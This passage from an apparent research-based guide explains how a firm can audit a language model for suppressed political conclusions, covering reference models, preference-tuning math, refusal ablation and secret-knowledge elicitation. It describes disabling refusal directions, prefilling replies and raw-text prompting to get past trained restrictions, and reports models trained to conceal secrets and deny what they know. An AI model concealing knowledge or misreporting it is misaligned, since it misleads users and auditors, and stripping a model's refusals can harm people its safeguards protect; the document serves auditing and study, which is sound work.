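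The firm can also run the search in two rounds. Suppose the model treats 20 of the 400 topics differently, and the firm tests each topic with 80% power. The first round would flag about 16 of the 20 and 19 of the other 380, so more than half of the flagged topics would be false alarms. If the firm then tested those 35 topics again with newly written prompts, about 13 of the real differences and one false alarm would remain.

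The two rounds would miss about seven real differences, so an unflagged topic may still have one. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest effect that each of their tests could reliably detect. In 36 of 87 cases, the estimated effect was smaller than that, and they call those results uninformative rather than evidence of no effect. With only ten prompts per topic, most of the firm's 400 results would probably be uninformative too.

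## Comparing the tuned model with its base model or another reference

Suppose the firm labels the model's replies carefully and finds that the model calls the election rigged in 2 of 1,000 briefings. This is evidence of a constraint only if an unconstrained model would reach that conclusion much more often. The same briefings could equally come from a model that hides a fifth of its answers or from one that hides nothing. The firm therefore needs to compare them with answers from another source, and what a difference means depends on the source it chooses.

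### Choosing a reference

| Reference | What a difference points to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Training after the base stage | Often unreleased, and hard to question |
| Earlier checkpoint | One particular stage of training | Very few developers release any |
| Sibling model | Training that the two models don't share | May have the same constraint |
| Rival models | The developer's data, tuning or filters | Differ in too many ways at once |
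| Outside sources | A departure from the evidence | Can't separate tuning from ignorance |

The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) names Marin and Apertus as other fully open projects. If a conclusion stopped appearing in the model's outputs between two Olmo 3 checkpoints, an auditor could search that stage's training data for the reason. Few firms use these models to brief analysts, but they are good for testing an audit method because anyone can check its findings against the training data.

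A sibling is another model from the same developer or one built on the same base model. The crawler's comparison of DeepSeek-R1-70B with the Llama model DeepSeek built it from was informative because the original Llama had not had DeepSeek's further training. Successive versions from one developer are less useful for comparison. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked several Alibaba models 16 questions in Chinese on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. An automatic judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Party line).

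| Model | Released | Refusals | Average score of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

All three scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings. An auditor who used Qwen3-8B as the reference for Qwen3.5-9B would correctly see that refusals had disappeared and the answers had barely changed, but these observations would make a heavily slanted model look like an improvement.

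Outside sources, such as election observers' reports, are the best guide to which conclusion the evidence supports, but they don't show how often an unrestricted model with the same knowledge would state it. A model may disagree with the observers because it never learned what they found.

A firm that rents a closed model can usually compare it only with rival models and outside sources. The base model is still worth studying in detail because its relation to the tuned model can be stated precisely.

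### The formula behind preference tuning

The formula given earlier for preference tuning comes from balancing the average score of the model's replies against a penalty for drift. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a single prompt, let $P_0(y)$ be the starting probability of reply $y$ and $r(y)$ its score. Training looks for the distribution $P$ that maximises

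$$\sum_y P(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes drift more costly. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The expression under the fraction line is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to one. Call its total $Z$ and divide by it to get

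$$P_T(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to maximise then becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_T)$. Training can't change $Z$, and the KL term is smallest when $P$ equals $P_T$, so $P_T$ is the best possible tuned model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior and the score as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for AI agents, with whole sequences of actions in place of replies.

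Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around to solve for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{P_T(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to prompt $x$, so it cancels when an auditor subtracts one reply's score from another's. An auditor who can see both models' probabilities can therefore calculate how strongly tuning favoured "the vote was fair" over "the government rigged it", in units of $\beta$, without seeing the raters' choices. Scores of single replies to different prompts aren't comparable, because $Z(x)$ changes with the prompt. But the firm can calculate the gap between the two verdicts for each of its ten countries and compare the gaps.

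Suppose the starting model reaches the "rigged" verdict in 20% of its replies, and each of these replies scores $8\beta$ less than any other. Their weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{-8}$, or about 0.000335, so the new share is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.000335}{0.2 \times 0.000335 + 0.8} \approx 0.000084$$

or about one reply in 12,000. The firm would need about 36,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing the verdict even once.

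Estimating the penalty from counts is less precise. If the firm finds the verdict in 200 of 1,000 replies from the starting model and in none of 1,000 from the tuned model, the tuned model's true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the odds of the verdict would have fallen by a factor of 83, so the penalty is at least $4.4\beta$. The firm can't tell from the counts whether it was $5\beta$, $8\beta$ or an outright ban.

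Korbak and colleagues also consider an outright ban, in which the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is 0 for forbidden replies and 1 for all others. The tuned distribution is then the truncated distribution from the earlier example with conclusions A, B and C. Preference tuning is a softer version of this ban, since it makes a conclusion rare without setting its probability to zero.

### When rare becomes never

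A service's sampling settings can remove even that small probability. Many services discard unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a briefing reaches the words "the election was" and "rigged" has a probability of 0.0084%, such a service will drop that token every time. A lower temperature has a similar effect. With only two possible next tokens, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between them, which turns one in 12,000 into about one in 140 million.

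These settings affect the reference too. A verdict that the base model reaches 3% of the time may disappear under a 95% cut-off, and the comparison would then show no difference. If the interface allows it, the firm should first run both models at the same temperature with no cut-off. A second run with the analysts' usual settings would show how much the settings add to the gap.

A trained model may also differ from what the formula predicts. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a badly chosen target from a failure to reach the target, and either could explain a missing conclusion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the formula describes what training approaches as it converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. If the developer stopped early, the ratio between the two models still describes how the answers changed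 but no longer measures what the raters preferred.

A weak penalty creates a different problem. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the highest-scoring strategy is to give the single best reply every time. Even a slight preference for one answer would then eliminate the rest. The frequencies of the other conclusions help to detect this. Suppose the reference gives conclusions A, B and C in 50%, 30% and 20% of replies. If the tuned model gives A in 99%, B has nearly vanished along with C, so training has probably narrowed the model's answers in general. If only C disappears and A and B keep their 5:3 ratio, the change is specific to C.

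The result also depends on which model the auditor uses as $P_0$. Rafailov and colleagues start preference tuning from a model that has already learned to imitate example replies. If the base model states a conclusion 20% of the time, the model after imitation 1%, and the final model 0.9%, then imitation caused almost all of the drop. An auditor who compared only the last two models would miss most of it, and one who compared only the first and last couldn't tell which stage caused it.

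### Problems with using a base model

A base model may follow a question with more questions, so the auditor has to give it an unfinished document to complete instead. The way the document begins affects how often the model reaches a given verdict. It might call an election "rigged" 70% of the time when the page begins like an observer mission's report, but 1% of the time when it begins like a ministry's press release. Both rates would be accurate predictions of how such documents end, so the base model has no single rate to use as the reference.

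The firm can partly deal with this by writing several openings and using each one for every country. If the base model is equally harsh on two countries with similar evidence, and the tuned model is much gentler on one, the choice of opening can't easily explain the change. The firm could make the match closer by giving the tuned model the same unfinished documents, but that model was trained mostly on conversations, so it may behave differently on them than in the analysts' briefings.

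Many developers don't release a base model. *Olmo 3* gives the example of Qwen 3 32B, whose tuned weights are public but whose base model is not. A released base model may also have limits of its own. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that base models already refuse a substantial share of requests, which suggests that tuning partly strengthens an existing tendency. If the base model already avoids a verdict, the comparison will understate how much the tuned model avoids.

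Token probabilities would make the comparison much less work. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares models by the probability each one assigns to the words of the same text, so an auditor doesn't have to wait for a rare sentence to appear and can even score sentences that neither model wrote. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) pairs 31 facts on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party with false alternatives. A positive margin means that a model assigns a higher probability to the true statement. One 8-billion-parameter model had a margin of +17.96 for the statement that the government sent soldiers against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square, but −17.56 for the statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. The result for one sentence is therefore a poor guide to the next, even within one topic. Many commercial interfaces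 show probabilities only for tokens the model has just produced, or show none, so their customers have to sample and count instead.

The base model's training text may itself be censored. Pan and Xu (2026) point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of internet censorship have left Chinese-language text with little about subjects such as protests. If a government has kept who owns a port out of the press, the base model and the tuned model may both leave it out. The firm would see no difference between them and might wrongly conclude that nothing is missing. Comparing the tuned model with rival models trained on other text can help reveal such gaps.

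### Chinese models and their rivals

Pan and Xu compared four models developed in China (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five developed elsewhere (three GPT models and two versions of Llama 2). DeepSeek and GPT-4o dated from 2025 and the rest from 2023. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, taking the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

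In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other five models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the replies with benchmark answers and counted the replies that missed every key point. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies did, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China that they could assess. BaiChuan's rate was only 8.3%, perhaps because it refused so often that it had fewer chances to be wrong. Some of the inaccurate replies disputed the question and others avoided the main point. One invented an answer, describing the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology.

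Such differences could come from Chinese training text, weaker technology or deliberate restriction. Pan and Xu used three comparisons to separate these explanations.

They first asked the questions in English. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should have done much better in English. All the models refused less in English, but the change within each model was much smaller than the difference between the two groups.

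The researchers then looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss publicly. Poor technology or different customers should have affected the answers to these questions too, but the difference between the groups was much smaller.

Finally, they compared models released before and after China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before then, refused far less than the others. This is weak evidence because it rests on a single model, whose academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

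The results make weak technology an unlikely explanation for most of the difference, but they are less decisive about whether training text explains it. Censors remove text about dissidents and leave text about ordinary regulations, so a model that had learned only from censored text would also do worse on the sensitive questions. The English test helps to check this explanation, although a developer could have filtered its English text too. China's rules require lawful training data, and the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources". A developer can therefore restrict a model deliberately through its training text, in which case deliberate restriction and training text both explain the difference.

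The refusals are better evidence of restriction than the inaccurate answers, since a model that merely lacks information can easily make something up. However, the researchers' automatic count of refusals included short replies with phrases such as "I don't know", some of which may have reflected a real lack of information. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor, but they do not claim to have shown that it caused the refusals.

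A comparison between groups of rivals also depends on which models are in each group. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four Chinese models with four American ones on 58 political requests and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The difference in refusal rates between the groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But about 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a result at least that large (p = 0.243), so this one could easily be due to chance.

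The number of questions can also change the result. Frank screened 46 models by comparing how often each one censored questions about China and matching questions about Western countries. With eight questions of each kind, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 appeared to censor the questions about China 88 percentage points more often. With 32 of each kind, the difference was nine points. Baidu's ERNIE shifted in the opposite direction, from censoring the questions about China 50 points less often to censoring them 74 points more often.

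Liu and colleagues got clearer results by varying the country in a request and comparing each model's responses with its own. The Chinese models refused political requests about China more often than otherwise identical requests about a foreign or invented country. The firm can run matched prompts like these on both its own model and a rival. Suppose its own model refuses 34% of prompts about the country with the port and 14% of the same prompts about another country, while the rival refuses 12% and 10%. The difference is 20 points for the firm's model and two for the rival. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 18 points, which can't come from general caution or from any feature of the prompts that affects all models equally.

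### Finding unexpected differences from outputs

All these comparisons start with a suspected topic, but other tools look for any systematic difference between two models' replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) built one that sent both models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations and had another language model describe how each pair of replies differed. The tool then grouped similar descriptions, turned each group into a hypothesis such as "model A gives more dangerous advice", and tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. It needs only text, so it works on closed models.

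The researchers tested the tool on a Qwen model that they knew had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The tool found the harmful advice, and the hypothesis identified the right model whenever it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. The tool also found that the fine-tuned model's replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found an undocumented change in formatting. A manual check confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

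The tool failed on a Gemma model that had been trained to assume its user was a woman. This assumption never appeared in the model's replies to the test prompts, and few of the prompts were likely to elicit it. The tool instead reported shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning but not the trait the researchers had planted. A second method, based on features of a model that processed the replies, failed in the same way. Kempf and colleagues warn that their evaluation can check the differences a tool reports but can't count the ones it misses.

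*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) added a stricter test. Its tool sorts prompts by subject and proposes one difference between the models for each group. A separate model then scores how well each new reply fits the proposed difference, without being told which model wrote it. The tool keeps a proposed difference only if these scores separate the two models after a correction for the number of tests. When the researchers gave one of two identical models a hidden personality through its instructions, the tool identified the personality in every run, even from prompts on other subjects.

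They then compared models before and after three real changes, using three collections of prompts. The table shows the average number of differences that passed the test.

| Change to the model | Personality statements (135 groups) | Sentence openings about people and groups (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
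| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Editing ten facts in a model had surprisingly wide effects. One of the facts concerned the capital of Albania, and the edited model described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. A conventional yes-or-no test detected almost no change.

The Harry Potter case is closer to the firm's problem, because someone had removed a narrow subject and tried to leave everything else alone. The personality prompts showed no sign of the removal. The sentence openings revealed vaguer and less accurate answers, but the effect was weak, and nothing in the results identified Harry Potter as the missing subject.

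A firm that runs such a tool on everyday prompts will probably learn about formatting, length and tone. If only two prompts in 1,000 concern the port, a change in how the model treats the president's family has almost no chance of passing the test. The firm should use its analysts' past requests, grouped by country, and treat any difference it finds as a hypothesis to test on a new set of matched pairs. The method works particularly well for comparing last month's version with this month's, because the two should otherwise be very similar.

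### Disabling the refusal mechanism

When the weights are public, researchers can also make a reference from the tuned model itself. In an ablation comparison, they disable an internal component that seems to cause refusals and compare the model's replies before and after. Unlike a base model, the altered model still follows instructions, and it was trained on the same text as the tuned model and has almost the same weights. If it answers a question that the tuned model refused, the tuned model did not refuse simply because it was unable to produce an answer.

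The idea became prominent with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, the researchers found one direction, meaning a pattern in the model's internal activity, that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga, giving as its reason that yoga can be dangerous.

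Joad and colleagues later studied 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of dangerous requests, of unclear questions, and of requests that treat the model as a person. They found that each kind had its own direction. Most pairs of directions had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Strengthening any of the directions made the models refuse more requests of all kinds, but the style of the refusals depended on the direction, ranging from moral objections to statements that the model has no body.

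After the direction for safety refusals was disabled, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the unclear, unanswerable or personal requests. Even disabling what the 11 kinds of refusal have in common left between 13% and 31% of refusals, depending on the model. An auditor therefore can't assume that an altered model has no refusals left, and the model may be able to answer a question that it still refuses.

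Political refusals may also be separate from safety refusals. Frank compared the directions for political sensitivity and for safety in five models and found them almost unrelated in four. In the fifth, Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, the similarity was 0.93 in the early layers with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with a broader set. A model altered to stop safety refusals might therefore still refuse political requests.

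Frank also disabled the political direction in four models. In three of them, accuracy rose only slightly. Human reviewers rated 17 of these models' 32 replies as accurate, compared with 15 of 32 before, and the number of evasive replies fell from six to four. Frank nevertheless concluded that the three models answered accurately after the change. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, made up answers instead of refusing. It described the attack on Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen Square, and only 1% of its 96 replies were accurate. Frank attributes this to the model storing its knowledge of the events too close to its policy on discussing them for one to be removed without the other.

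An altered model's answer is therefore not necessarily what the original would have said if it had not refused. The altered model also keeps every constraint that doesn't take the form of a refusal. *Refusal Steering*, which switched off political refusals in Chinese models, notes that their answers still reflect their original training data and alignment. A model that has learned to repeat an official narrative can keep repeating it. A model such as Qwen3.5-9B, which refused none of Frank's Chinese questions, would have hardly any refusals to remove.

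Ablation requires access to the weights, so most deployers will encounter it only in other people's research. They should check that the research covers the model they use. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B, refusals fell from five to four out of 48, a difference that chance could explain.

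## Testing whether the model knows what it leaves out

A reference can show that a tuned model rarely states a conclusion, but not whether the model knows enough to state it. When the firm attached a file about the port to its requests, ignorance couldn't explain why the model left out the owner. It could explain the omission in the analysts' everyday requests, which come without a file. If the model never learned who owns the port, the firm can give it the court filings, but a model that learned in training to avoid the subject may leave the family out even with the filings attached.

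*Inside-Out* (2025) points out that researchers have not agreed on what it means for a language model to know something. For an audit, it is enough to say that a model knows a fact if it can produce the fact, or pick it out from false alternatives, more often than chance.

### Signs of knowledge

The simplest sign that a model knows what it leaves out is an occasional correct answer. Suppose the president's family owns the port through a holding company with an unusual name. If the model gives that name in three of 100 replies, it has almost certainly learned it, because nobody would guess it. Saying only that the president's family owns the port is weaker evidence, since a model might guess that about any authoritarian country. The firm can check by asking the same question about ports that no ruling family owns. If the model makes the claim about those ports just as often, it is probably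 guessing.

The model may also give the answer in a different setting. It might never mention the family in a political briefing but name the holding company in a list of port investors. The new request must not contain the answer, or the model could repeat it.

A third approach is to ask the model to judge statements written by someone else. The firm could show it four claims about who owns the port, each in a separate conversation, with only one of them true. If the model accepts the true claim and rejects the others, it knows something about who the owner is. If it accepts all four, it is just agreeing with whatever it is shown. If it rejects the true claim, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may believe the claim is false or may have learned to deny it.

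### Ninety questions about censored topics

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report the fullest test of these ideas on commercial models. They studied two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Both often refuse or falsely answer questions about subjects such as Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs, but occasionally answer them correctly.

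The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics and kept 90 for the main test. To find out what a good answer would contain, they asked GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't have these restrictions, each question 20 times. They broke its replies into individual facts, discarded any that appeared fewer than three times, and had another model check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts.

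Each Qwen model then answered every question ten times. An automatic judge marked each fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted. The researchers scored each reply on its own, as a user would see it, and also pooled the ten replies to each question, as an investigator might. In the pooled score, a fact counts as recovered if more replies state it than contradict it.

An average reply from Qwen3-32B contained 45% of the facts, and its pooled replies contained 69%, so repeating the question recovered many of the facts that a typical reply left out. The smaller model gave 14% of the facts in an average reply and 26.5% in its pooled replies. GPT-4.1-mini gave 82% in an average reply and 98% in its pooled replies, so even an unrestricted model left out almost a fifth of the facts in a single answer.

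### What each kind of elicitation recovered

Casademunt and colleagues then tried to elicit more facts from the models. The table shows the percentage of facts recovered from pooled replies and the percentage of individual replies that contradicted at least one fact.

| Kind of elicitation | Access needed | 32B: facts | 32B: false replies | 8B: facts | 8B: false replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
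| None | Any | 68.8 | 36.6 | 26.5 | 45.4 |
| Standing instruction to be truthful | Any | 76.1 | 35.2 | 26.9 | 36.2 |
| Earlier exchanges on unrelated facts | Any | 85.9 | 20.7 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| Starting the model's reply | Some services | 77.4 | 29.0 | 36.7 | 48.3 |
| Starting the user's next message | Raw text | 53.6 | 40.6 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| Continuing a plain document | Raw text | 85.1 | 16.9 | 60.9 | 29.4 |
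| Ablating refusals | Weights | 85.7 | 23.4 | 42.5 | 57.8 |
| Steering internal activity towards truth | Weights | 84.9 | 24.8 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Training on honesty | Weights | 77.3 | 32.9 | 73.2 | 37.0 |

"Raw text" means that the user controls the whole input, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

The most striking result came from honesty training, which raised the smaller model's pooled score from 26.5% to 73.2%, although the training examples had nothing to do with the censored topics. They showed an assistant truthfully assessing whether its previous answer had been honest. Qwen3-32B wrote the examples, so the missing facts can't have come from a Western model and must already have been in the smaller model's weights.

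It is less clear whether honesty made the difference. Training on a standard set of chat examples also made the replies more truthful, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers had a DeepSeek model rewrite the answers in that set. The original answers may have carried attitudes uncommon in Chinese models, or further training may have partly undone the censorship. The earlier exchanges raise a similar doubt, because random chat worked nearly as well as factual questions. Filling the conversation with other material may simply weaken a habit that the model learned mostly from single questions.

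Ablation, which disables the internal pattern behind refusals, worked well on the larger model. On the smaller one, it cut refusals from 17.6% to 0.6% but raised the share of false replies from 45.4% to 57.8%. Many questions that the model had refused apparently got false answers instead, as happened with Frank's ablated Qwen3-8B. (Casademunt and colleagues used ablated versions that others had published and lightly retrained to repair damage, so the retraining may account for part of the result.)

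The smaller model's lowest rate of false replies, 14.9%, is misleading. It came when the researchers wrote the start of the user's next message, and the model then wrote so little that an average reply contained only 8.6% of the facts. A firm that judged methods by false statements alone would choose the method that revealed the fewest facts.

No method removed all the falsehoods. Even after honesty training, 37% of the smaller model's replies contradicted at least one fact. Pooling helps the firm find out what a model knows, but any single elicited reply may still be wrong.

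### How the choice of questions shaped the results

The 90 questions were chosen because Qwen3-32B scored poorly on them, so they are not a fair sample of what these models are asked about China. Casademunt and colleagues began with 960 questions, got five replies to each from Qwen3-32B and had a judge score the replies for accuracy. A false reply scored 0, a refusal 50 and a true reply 100. They took the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

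Under this rule, a question that the model always refused averaged 50, while one with three false replies and two true ones averaged 40 and so was more likely to be chosen. The test therefore favours questions that the model sometimes answers truthfully over those it always refuses. This helps explain why Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4% of the time and recovered so many facts without elicitation.

The choice also puts ablation at a disadvantage. The researchers expect ablation would easily have come first on questions the models always refuse. The firm should therefore look at how its own model fails before choosing a method.

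Under this rule, a question with five false replies averaged 0 and went to the front of the queue. But a model may answer falsely every time because it doesn't know the answer, so some of the facts that no method recovered may be ones that Qwen3-32B never learned.

### Three larger models

Casademunt and colleagues repeated the test on three much larger open-weight models, using two methods that had worked well and needed no access to the weights. The table shows the percentage of the facts that appeared in the pooled replies.

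| Model | No elicitation | Earlier exchanges | Plain document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 87.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 67.2 | 80.5 |

Without elicitation, 49% of the facts never came up in any of DeepSeek-R1's ten replies, and an auditor who stopped there could easily have concluded that the model didn't know them. When the conversation included earlier exchanges, only 4% never came up. The model's written reasoning often included the observation that the user had been asking a range of factual questions, which seems to have made it more likely to answer the sensitive one.

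False replies fell from 38% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 with the plain document, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 4%, but only from 44% to 31% for Qwen3.5 with earlier exchanges. The study did not include closed models with similar restrictions, so its success rates may not carry over to a commercial service.

### Asking a model to judge its own answers

A model that gives a false answer can often identify it as false. Casademunt and colleagues showed each of the two smaller Qwen models its own earlier replies as if another model had written them, and asked whether the replies were accurate. They also asked the model, straight after a reply, whether it had just said anything inaccurate. For comparison, GPT-4.1-mini judged the same replies.

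| Judge | 32B: false replies caught | 32B: true replies flagged | 8B: false replies caught | 8B: true replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Same model, as another's work | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Same model, asked to confess | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Qwen3-32B judged its own replies with 86% accuracy, averaged across true and false replies, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1-mini. The gap was wider for the smaller model, at 83% and 96%, mainly because it flagged so many true replies. The rate at which it flagged them is uncertain, with a standard error of nine percentage points.

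Asking the model to confess worked much worse. The smaller model said it had made errors in about half of its truthful replies but only a fifth of its false ones. The firm should therefore present a statement as someone else's. Any deployer can do this through an ordinary interface, and the model doesn't have to write the sensitive answer itself.

The researchers excluded ambiguous replies, such as those that stated few of the facts but contradicted none. Replies like these concern the firm most. A briefing that describes the port's cranes but not its owner may contain nothing false, so a model could correctly call it accurate. The firm would do better to ask the model about the missing fact, alongside false alternatives.

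False alarms also add up when most briefings are true. If 10% of 1,000 briefings contain false claims, a judge as accurate as Qwen3-32B would flag about 81 of the 100 false ones and 75 of the 900 true ones, so only about half of its flags would be correct.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Questions about Chinese politics have known answers, but nobody can be sure which ones a given model has learned. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this problem by building models whose knowledge they could control. One model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but wouldn't reveal what the instruction meant. A third always answered as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender.

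The researchers first checked that each model had learned its secret. For example, the third model could answer multiple-choice questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender. A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. It was told in advance what kind of secret to look for, which is more help than the firm would have.

The table shows how well the auditor did when the questions pressed the model to reveal its secret. The figures for the word and the gender are the percentage of guesses that were correct. The figures for the instruction are scores out of 100 for how similar the best of five guesses was to the true instruction.

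| What the auditor received | Access needed | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply | Any | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Also a reply after many examples of revealed secrets | Any | 2 | 18 | 56 |
| Also a reply that the auditor had started | Some services | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Also a user's message that the auditor had started | Raw text | 7 | 97 | 98 |
| Also the most useful reading of internal activity | Weights | 4 | 52 | 87 |

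For the gender model, a score of 50% is no better than chance. The most useful tool differed from secret to secret, and an auditor wouldn't know beforehand which one to trust. For gender, the other three tools raised the score only to between 58% and 66%.

Access to the weights therefore helped less than control over the text. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so a tool has little to detect. When the auditor asked the first model for ordinary hints, the model had to draw on its secret word to answer. The auditor then succeeded 42% of the time from the replies alone, and readings of internal activity raised this to between 62% and 85%.

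Models built to hide a known secret are useful for checking whether a method can work, because researchers can tell when a guess is wrong. They are a poor guide to which method will work on a real model. Starting the user's next message was the best method for all three built models, but it made both Qwen models reveal less than they did without elicitation. Cywiński and colleagues taught each secret in one short round of training, whereas a commercial model's restrictions may come from several long stages and affect its internal activity in less obvious ways.

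Even small details of the training can make a built model too easy to read. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. The models' internal activity became so biased towards their secrets that the reading tools looked unrealistically good on the word model. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation corrected this. Censored commercial models avoid such artefacts, but an auditor who fails to recover a fact from one can't check whether the model ever contained it.

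### How elicitation misleads

Elicitation can produce an answer that the model doesn't know to be true. If the firm asks the model to write as a furious opponent of the president, it may accuse the family of owning the port only because such opponents write that way. Writing the start of the model's reply for it carries the same risk if that opening assumes a guilty owner. Casademunt and colleagues used openings that only restated the question.

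The firm can measure the problem by trying the same method on ports that have no connection to a ruling family. Suppose the elicited model names the president's family in 60 of 100 replies about the port. If it makes the equivalent claim in 55 of 100 replies about the unconnected ports, the method mostly produces accusations whether or not they are true, and one such reply about a new port would raise the probability that the family owns it from 50% to only 52%. If it makes the claim in only four of 100, the same reply would raise the probability from 50% to 94%.

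Readings of internal activity can also lead an auditor to false answers. Cywiński and colleagues gave their auditor readings from the original model, which had never learned the secret word. The auditor's success rate on ordinary hints fell from 42% to between 9% and 30%, because the irrelevant readings drew it away from guesses that the hints supported.

The opposite error is to conclude that a model lacks information because it doesn't output it. The word model certainly contained its secret, but the best method for direct questions in the main test found it only 7% of the time. Training had strongly suppressed one particular English word, and the success rate improved notably when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

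*Inside-Out* suggests that this kind of error is common even without a planted secret. It compared ranking possible answers to factual questions by what three models would output with ranking them by the models' internal activity. Ranking by internal activity consistently measured more knowledge than any output-based method, by a relative 40% on average. With a gap of that size, if the best output-based method showed that a model knew 50 facts, the internal method would show 70.

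This also means that hidden knowledge is not proof of suppression. A model may fail to state an ordinary fact just because the question didn't bring it to the surface, as with Tom Cruise's mother. To tell the two apart, the firm needs a comparison fact that is about as well documented but not sensitive, such as who owns a port in one of the other nine countries. Let $o$ be the share of ordinary replies that state the fact and $e$ the share of elicited replies that do. The extra gain for the suspected fact is

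$$(e_{\text{port}} - o_{\text{port}}) - (e_{\text{comp}} - o_{\text{comp}})$$

Suppose the comparison fact rises from 62% to 78% and the suspected one from 4% to 71%. The gains are 16 and 67 points, so ordinary difficulty in recall doesn't explain 51 points of the second gain. Several comparison facts are better than one, because even well-documented facts vary in how easily a model recalls them.

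If elicitation finds nothing, the firm should first check that its method works. It could test the method on 20 facts about other countries that its model sometimes states and sometimes omits. If the method recovers 15 of them but nothing about the port, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the information. This result still wouldn't rule out suppression, because the restriction on the port may be stronger than whatever made the model omit the other facts.

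### Access to internal activity in December 2026

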